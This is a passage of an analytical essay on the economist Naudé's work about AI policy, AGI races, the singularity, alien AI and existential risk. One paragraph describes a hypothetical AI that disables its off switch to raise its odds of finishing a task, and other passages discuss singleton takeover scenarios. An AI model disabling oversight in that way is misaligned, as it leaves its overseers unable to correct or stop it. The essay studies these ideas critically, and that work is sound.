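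Their equations leave out procurement, but it is easy to add, and its effect depends on which team the government pays. In their column, they list helping with the high sunk costs of a friendly AGI as one aim of procurement. If a government pays a quarter of team 1's costs, the chance of AGI rises from 0.30 to 0.325. If it pays more than a quarter of team 2's costs, team 2 displaces team 1. If team 2 is the friendly one, this achieves the same as the tax without needing power over team 1, which may be in another country. The disadvantages are that AGI is somewhat more likely than under the tax and that a rival government may respond with its own subsidy.

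Naudé and Dimitri also aim for transparency, which could backfire, given Armstrong and colleagues' finding about public capabilities. A contract could perhaps require teams to publish their safety methods but let them keep their capabilities secret, though Naudé and Dimitri don't distinguish between the two.

### What a contract can enforce

Naudé and Dimitri's *Public Procurement and Innovation for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) develops the procurement idea in more detail, though only for narrow AI. They start from market failures. Firms don't pay for the harm that biased or unsafe products do to others, and competition can lead them to spend too little on safety. Firms also face no penalty for ignoring the many ethical guidelines that exist. A few large companies also hold most of the data, so machine learning may serve their profits more than society.

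The EU's pre-commercial procurement offers a way to reward better behaviour. A public authority describes the problem it wants to solve, including any ethical requirements, and invites firms to submit designs. It asks some of them to build prototypes, then chooses a smaller group to make a few units for testing. The European Commission suggests keeping at least two firms to the end, so that no single solution becomes dominant. The authority buys only research this way and must hold a separate tender for the finished product, whereas an innovation partnership covers both stages.

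Naudé and Dimitri's examples include a telemedicine system for intensive care units and robots that disinfect hospitals. The procedure suits such products much better than AGI. It deliberately keeps competitors in the contest, whereas their race model led them to prefer having few. An open tender at the end also makes little sense if the first team to succeed dominates the world.

They add a small formal model. A firm's chance of success approaches a ceiling a as it spends more, at a speed that depends on b. It invests only if a·b·R is greater than 1, where R is its revenue from a successful product. If the authority promises to pay p for success and q for failure, the condition becomes

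a·b·(R + p − q) > 1

If a = 0.5, b = 1 and revenue is €1.5 million, the left side of the original condition is 0.75 (with all sums in millions), so the firm does nothing. If the authority pays €1.5 million more for success than for failure, the left side rises to 1.5, and the firm spends about €0.4 million for a 17% chance of success.

A firm's chance of getting the contract rises with the ethical level of its project, and is zero if the firm ignores ethics. But Naudé and Dimitri also assume that money spent on ethics adds as much to the chance of technical success as any other money. Taken literally, this assumption removes the conflict between safety and speed. The firm should then spend its whole budget on ethics, because that would improve its chance of getting the contract without reducing its chance of technical success.

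Naudé and Dimitri have stronger evidence that procurement increases innovation than that it steers it. Czarnitzki and colleagues estimated that German tenders with innovation-related components raised sales of new products and services by €13 billion in 2012, while ordinary tenders had no detectable effect. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese facial recognition firms produced more software, for commercial customers as well as the state, after winning contracts that gave them access to more government data. Procurement did steer AI in that case, but towards surveillance, which Naudé and Dimitri count among its harms.

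They recognise that the authority must be able to check what it buys. They suggest outside audits, bounties for people who find bias or safety faults, and "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to expose its flaws. An AI that keeps learning may stop meeting the requirements after delivery, so the checks must continue. The government also needs its own experts to do them.

European policy since 2025 shows how little leverage a public buyer may have. *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose* (Sinha, 2025) reports that the European Commission is committing €1.3 billion between 2025 and 2027, including plans to acquire generative AI applications. This creates demand for applications that already exist, whereas Naudé and Dimitri wanted governments to intervene while research is still under way. The sum is also small beside the leading developers' revenue. Spending all of it on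 Anthropic would add less than 1% a year to that company's sales. In Naudé and Dimitri's terms, R is already so large that the leading developers will invest without a public contract and can refuse its conditions.

Smaller buyers can still influence the AI systems they use themselves. According to the OECD's *AI in public procurement*, Chile's procurement agency has standard tender documents for AI projects that require transparency, privacy, non-discrimination and explainability. These requirements may well protect citizens from a badly designed government system, but they would hardly restrain a company racing towards AGI with private money.

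### Patents

The remaining proposal is to change patent law. Naudé and Dimitri cite the World Economic Forum's warning that an AGI could itself make inventions, and that patents on these would give its owner a huge first-mover advantage. They argue that patent protection would raise the returns from the race and so draw in more teams, though they leave careful modelling of this to future research.

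Proposition 1 doesn't imply that patents would increase the number of teams, because only the team with the highest coefficient enters. If patents double the prize, ρ rises to 3.5 for team 1 and 2.5 for team 2, so team 1 still races alone but invests more than twice as much as before. Unless teams tie, patents can add an entrant only if no team would have raced without them.

The claim holds if both teams maximise profit. With a prize of 0.4 instead of 1, only team 1 would invest, and team 2 would join once the prize exceeded about 0.44. Weaker patent protection reduces investment under either assumption, so the reform might help even though their reason for it is doubtful. Unlike the tax, the reform doesn't require measuring friendliness, so it discourages friendly and unfriendly AGI alike.

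### Can the state be trusted?

Both remedies depend on a government that will act in the public interest when it scores an AGI for the tax or chooses contractors for procurement. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024) still relied on such a government when they recommended procurement as an incentive for ethical AI in *Directing Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Diffusion*. Naudé was much less confident a year later in *Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs* (2025), where he argues that technology billionaires are eroding Western democracy, above all in the United States. Their share of the world's billionaires rose from 3% in 2001 to over 13% in 2024. Six technology companies spent $61.5 million on lobbying in 2024 and employed nearly 300 lobbyists, about one for every two members of Congress. Their platforms also let them watch their users and influence what the public believes.

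Naudé expects the industry's turn to the military to make matters worse. The top five defence contracts that Silicon Valley firms won between 2019 and 2022 were worth at least $53 billion in total. Much of this work is secret, so voters and Congress cannot easily examine it. As in his 2024 lecture, he attributes the turn to a shortage of profitable growth elsewhere.

Naudé's statistical evidence is weak. He plots the rising number of billionaires against a falling democracy score in the ten countries with the most billionaires, but two trends over the same years don't show that one caused the other. Germany and Canada have many billionaires and stable democracies. Naudé suggests this is because their fortunes come from older industries, which is plausible but hard to test on so few countries. His explanation for the military turn is also weaker now, because AI companies have found far more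 commercial demand than he thought possible. The lobbying figures don't depend on either argument, and richer companies can afford more lobbyists.

Even modest influence over the government could defeat the remedies. In the example with a friendly team 2, a score of 0.7 for team 1 means a 30% tax, which puts team 1 out of the race. If team 1 persuades the government to raise the score to 0.8, the tax falls to 20% and team 1 stays in. Procurement could fail just as easily, because a defence ministry might ask only for an AI that obeys it.

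Naudé concludes that efforts to regulate the digital economy will fail unless governments also break up the oligarchy and dismantle the "Permanent War Economy", in which military spending props up growth. He doesn't explain how voters who are losing power could achieve this. He also doesn't apply the argument to the AGI race, where breaking up companies could conflict with his earlier preference for few competitors. If a government split team 1 into two equally strong companies, Naudé and Dimitri's model predicts that they would invest a total of 1.5 and that the chance of AGI would stay at 0.30. But the two companies would be evenly matched, which is the most dangerous case in the Oxford model when capabilities are public.

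## What does Naudé say about AI and the end of humanity or civilisation?

In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2022) discussed three subjects that economists had neglected. The first was the use of *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, as a model for designing AI. The second was the singularity and the singleton that might follow it, a single agent with decisive power over the world. The third was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A version of the paper appeared in *Artificial Intelligence: Economic Perspectives and Models* (2024), his book with Thomas Gries and Dimitri.

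Expected utility maximisation connects these subjects. An agent that follows this rule assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. Economists often assume that people behave this way, and many AI researchers have tried to build machines that do. A machine that followed the rule and outclassed everyone else could become a singleton. If two such machines met in space, each would have to calculate whether to destroy the other. People can also use the rule to decide how much to sacrifice to avoid extinction.

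### The mythical agent

Naudé calls *homo economicus* a "mythical agent", since real people are less consistent and worse at calculation. A machine could come closer, but its behaviour would then be only as good as its utility function. Suppose an AI gets a utility of 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise. It has a 90% chance of finishing if people can switch it off, and a 99% chance if it disables the switch. It will disable the switch, although nobody gave it the goal of staying on. Its designers could subtract 0.2 for disabling the switch, but they would have to think of every such shortcut in advance.

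AI theorists call aims of this kind instrumental goals. In the *Introduction* to their book, Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024) say that economic decision theory can help AI designers deal with such goals, with utility functions that change over time, and with coordination among several agents. But they say the theory works only in "small worlds", where the agent can list the outcomes and attach probabilities to them. They conclude that AI systems built on it will stay narrow, and that worries about alignment in such systems may be better described as ordinary safety issues.

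This is reassuring only about AI built that way. Today's language models mostly have no explicit utility function. A general AI without one could still pursue something its designers didn't intend, and *Homo economicus* would then be a poor model of its behaviour, as it is of people's.

The agent is also a misleading model of how decisions are made. The theory identifies the best choice but not the reasoning that leads to it. In *An Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Gries, Naudé and Dimitri (2024) think economists could learn about that reasoning from AI research. That reasoning matters for alignment because people make mistakes. An AI that assumed its user was *homo economicus* would conclude that a smoker who keeps failing to quit prefers to smoke.

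### What a singularity would require

Explosive growth requires a feedback loop in which output produces ideas and ideas produce more output. In *Melancholy Hues*, Naudé (2023) describes how this loop used to run through population. New ideas made it possible to feed more people, and more people had more ideas, until families in richer countries began to have fewer children. An AGI could restore the loop, because money could then buy more researchers. Naudé later set this route to explosive growth aside as science fiction when he calculated AI's effect on research.

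A simple equation shows what the loop does. Let A be the stock of ideas, and let it grow according to

dA/dt = g × A^(1 + η)

If η is zero and g is 2%, A doubles every 35 years, about as fast as the world economy does now. If η is 0.5, the first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15, and A becomes infinite after 100 years, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. The singularity requires η to stay above zero, so each advance must keep speeding up the next.

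Naudé gives several reasons why AI would not cause explosive economic growth. Investors would have to pay to commercialise all the new ideas, and consumers would have to buy the results. In the growth model he built with Gries and Dimitri, AI increases inequality, which holds back consumption and cuts the explosion short. Energy is a further limit. If energy use keeps growing at 2.3% a year, then in about 400 years it will equal all the solar power that reaches the Earth, and the waste heat will boil the planet's surface.

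The energy limit is real, but it leaves room for enormous growth. Humanity uses about one ten-thousandth of the solar power that arrives at the top of the atmosphere. If output and energy use both grew by 30% a year, energy use would reach that amount in about 35 years, and the economy would be 10,000 times its present size. Naudé calls such a growth explosion short-lived, but it would still transform the world.

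A singleton requires one AI to get far ahead of all the others. In the scenario that Naudé takes from writers on AI safety, a system learns to improve itself, becomes superintelligent almost overnight and takes control within about forty years. In the book's *Introduction*, he and his co-authors instead expect a long series of small improvements, if anyone invents an AGI at all. Gradual progress would give rivals time to keep up, which would make a singleton less likely.

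### The dark forest

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, in such a vast and old universe, people have seen no sign of other civilisations. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2023) considers the explanation in Cixin Liu's novel *The Dark Forest* that other civilisations exist but hide. He adds that any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be a superintelligent AI. If civilisation on Earth is heading towards superintelligent AI, and Earth is typical, older civilisations have probably reached it already.

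The argument starts from the premise that every civilisation wants to survive. Resources are finite, so growing civilisations will eventually compete for them. None can be sure of another's intentions, because they are different species and the distances make communication slow. Even a primitive neighbour is a threat, since its technology might suddenly leap ahead. A civilisation therefore does best to keep quiet while it is undiscovered and to destroy any neighbour it discovers.

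Naudé sets this out as two small games. In the first, Earth can broadcast a signal or stay silent. If it broadcasts, an alien civilisation can reply, ignore the signal or strike. If the aliens strike, Earth loses 1 and they gain v, the value of removing a possible future threat. In every other outcome, both sides get 0. Since v is positive, the aliens would strike if Earth broadcast, so Earth stays silent. In the second game, the aliens already know about Earth and move first. If they did nothing, Earth would gain v by striking them, so they strike before it can.

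The payoffs make this result almost inevitable. A friendly reply is worth nothing, so Earth has no reason to broadcast even if the aliens are harmless. Naudé compares the situation to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but there both players would gain from cooperating, whereas here peace is worth no more than never meeting. A strike also has no downside for the attacker and always succeeds. Naudé mentions that it could reveal the attacker's position, but leaves this risk out of the games. Suppose Earth, if left alone, has a 1% chance of one day destroying the aliens, so that v is 0.01. If a strike carries a 2% chance of exposing the aliens to a third civilisation that destroys them, they should leave Earth alone. The argument therefore assumes that an attack would take few resources and carry little risk, in addition to its assumptions about survival, scarcity and suspicion.

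Naudé reports objections to the other premises. Fear of strangers is a product of human evolution, and a superintelligence might prefer to cooperate with others or avoid them. It might also not need other civilisations' planets. The physicist Michael Lampton suggests that an advanced civilisation could explore by remote sensing and make whatever it needs at home.

Naudé's second reason to fear aliens is that they may expand across the galaxy, to secure resources before others do or to defend themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the first, because a civilisation that fills the galaxy is hard to hide. He offers three explanations for why we haven't seen one. Earth may lie in an empty region, or humanity may have appeared early, in which case the economist Robin Hanson expects a meeting in around 500 million years. The third is a "Great Filter", a step between dead matter and a galactic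 civilisation that almost no life gets past. If N planets could support life, a fraction p of them produce intelligent life, and a fraction q of those civilisations colonise the galaxy, the expected number of colonisers is Npq. N is at least 7 × 10²⁰, so the absence of visible colonisers means that p or q is tiny. If q is tiny, humanity probably has a catastrophe ahead.

Naudé suggests that the catastrophe might be superintelligent AI, and sees this as a reason to take AI risk seriously. But in his own scenario, a superintelligence colonises the galaxy. An AI that destroyed its makers would then be as visible as they would have been, so it can't explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations.

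Naudé concludes that speeding up AI may be a wise precaution. He argues that humanity may eventually fall victim to an alien AGI, and that having its own would give it at least a small chance of survival. The timescales are a strong argument against this, because a century spent making AI safer is a negligible part of 500 million years, while an unsafe AGI could kill everyone long before any aliens arrive. He also recommends radio silence and not looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation, which is hard to reconcile with the growth he wants so that humanity can expand into space.

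### Longtermism and the price of extinction

Naudé presents the alien argument as a thought experiment. In his 2022 paper, he concluded that a singularity and existential risk from AI were "still science fiction". He still wanted economists to study them, as philosophers do, partly because he feared that the "Pascalian fanaticism of longtermism" would make the subject less credible. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most. "Pascalian" refers to Blaise Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

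Naudé cites Bostrom's estimate that each century of delay in colonising our part of the universe loses about 10³⁸ potential lives. A one in 10²⁰ chance of preventing such a delay is then worth 10¹⁸ lives, over a hundred million times the number of people alive today. Someone who maximised expected utility on this basis would sacrifice everyone alive for that chance.

Naudé and his co-authors take a related problem from the economist Martin Weitzman. If the probability of a disaster falls too slowly as its size increases, the expected loss is infinite. For instance, suppose a loss of 2 has a probability of 1/2, a loss of 4 has a probability of 1/4, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss. Under the theory, any sacrifice to avoid the risk is then justified, which doesn't help in choosing between policies. Naudé hopes that economists will find something better. Yet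 his own case for speeding up AI resembles the reasoning he calls fanatical, because it also rests on a remote danger with enormous stakes.

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, gets definite answers from expected utility by considering only people alive today. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long society should go on using an AI that brings both rapid growth and a risk of extinction. Suppose it raises consumption by 10% a year, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, the expected benefit of using the AI for T years and then stopping is

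e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

The first factor is the chance of surviving, and the second is the utility of being alive and richer. Their product is highest at T = 40. By then consumption has risen about 55-fold, and the chance of extinction has reached 33%. In *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, Stanford's economic policy institute quotes Jones as surprised that people with these preferences would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

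The result depends heavily on its assumptions. At a risk of 2% a year, the same people would never start using the AI. They would also be far more cautious if extra consumption lost its value faster. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If it were worth only a quarter as much, they would stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

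His later work concerns how much to spend on making AI safer. Jones (2025), in *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, ran many simulations with different assumptions about the danger and how well spending reduces it. In most of them, spending at least 1% of GDP a year for a decade was worthwhile. The exceptions mostly combined a low risk with ineffective safety measures. The average optimum was above 8% of GDP a year. These figures ignore future generations, and even modest concern for them raises the optimum a lot.

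The 1% annual risk is an assumption, so Jones's work cannot settle whether Naudé is right to call the danger science fiction. But it shows that people can take extinction seriously without accepting longtermism. People already pay to reduce small risks to their own lives, and valuing their lives the same way justifies spending large sums on AI safety unless the risk is very low or nothing can be done about it.

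### Energy, collapse and rebound

Naudé takes the danger of a collapse caused by energy and ecology much more seriously. He set out the argument in *Melancholy Hues* in May 2023 and at book length in *Economic Growth and Societal Collapse* the same year. He uses "collapse" to mean a rapid loss of a society's complexity, which people could survive.

In this argument, AI is a hope rather than a threat. Naudé divides the debate into "Malthusians", who believe nature limits growth, and "Cornucopians", who trust human ingenuity to overcome any limit. Populations are beginning to shrink and new ideas are getting harder to find, so Cornucopians need something to replace human researchers, and AGI is the obvious candidate. Naudé objects that AGI is still science fiction and that ideas require energy and materials. World GDP and fossil fuel use have risen almost in parallel since 1820, with a correlation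 of 0.97.

Naudé argues that technology can delay a collapse but probably cannot prevent one. The world economy used about 1.7 kg of materials per dollar of output in 1970 and 1.1 kg in 2019, but most of that improvement came before 2000, and total use kept rising. Efficiency can increase consumption by making products cheaper. He cites a calculation that meeting the Paris climate goals through efficiency would require emissions per unit of GDP to fall by 14% a year for at least three decades. He also rejects degrowth, the deliberate shrinking of rich economies, because it would cost far more per tonne of carbon than other measures and voters would refuse it. In his view, the remaining option is to accept a collapse, soften it and prepare for a rebound.

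The argument is stronger evidence that past progress has been too slow than that collapse must follow. Two series that both rise for two centuries will be highly correlated even if one could rise without the other. Naudé also objects that making renewable energy equipment takes fossil fuels, but that is true of today's factories and need not remain so. He is also more certain of collapse in some places than in others. He calls it inevitable in the subtitle and introduction of *Melancholy Hues*, but towards the end he writes only that some collapse "may be inevitable". In a paper on degrowth, he leaves open whether the future holds collapse or "unimaginable riches" from new technology.

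AI thus ranks well below energy in his account, although the two are closely linked. He thinks a rebound depends on technology that harnesses much more of the sun's power, and an AGI that sped up research could help develop it. Economic stagnation would leave the world more exposed to shocks, so he doesn't see less innovation as the safe choice.

### From a possible ban to faster AI

In the race paper, Naudé and Dimitri considered banning work on AGI because of the risk to humanity's existence. By 2023 Naudé was warning that stifling AI would increase that risk, and in 2024 he and his co-authors worried that governments might regulate AI "to a standstill". He had always thought AGI was far off, and that view barely changed. But his view of policy did change, as he came to see slowing down as a danger in itself.

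He had also become more confident about safety. In the *Introduction*, he and his co-authors call fears of human extinction exaggerated and even write that their models show AI will not cause extinction. A growth model can show that an economic explosion is unlikely, but not that a very capable AI would be harmless. They also argue that an AGI would emerge from a long design process, during which its makers could correct its faults. But they warn that an arms race could produce an AGI that is worse for human safety, and a team in a race may not take the time to correct those faults.

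Naudé has not committed to supporting faster AI development either. In the same year as the warning about regulation, he told an audience in Johannesburg that it might be best to say goodbye to AI. His reason was AI's demand for energy and water, not the risk of extinction.
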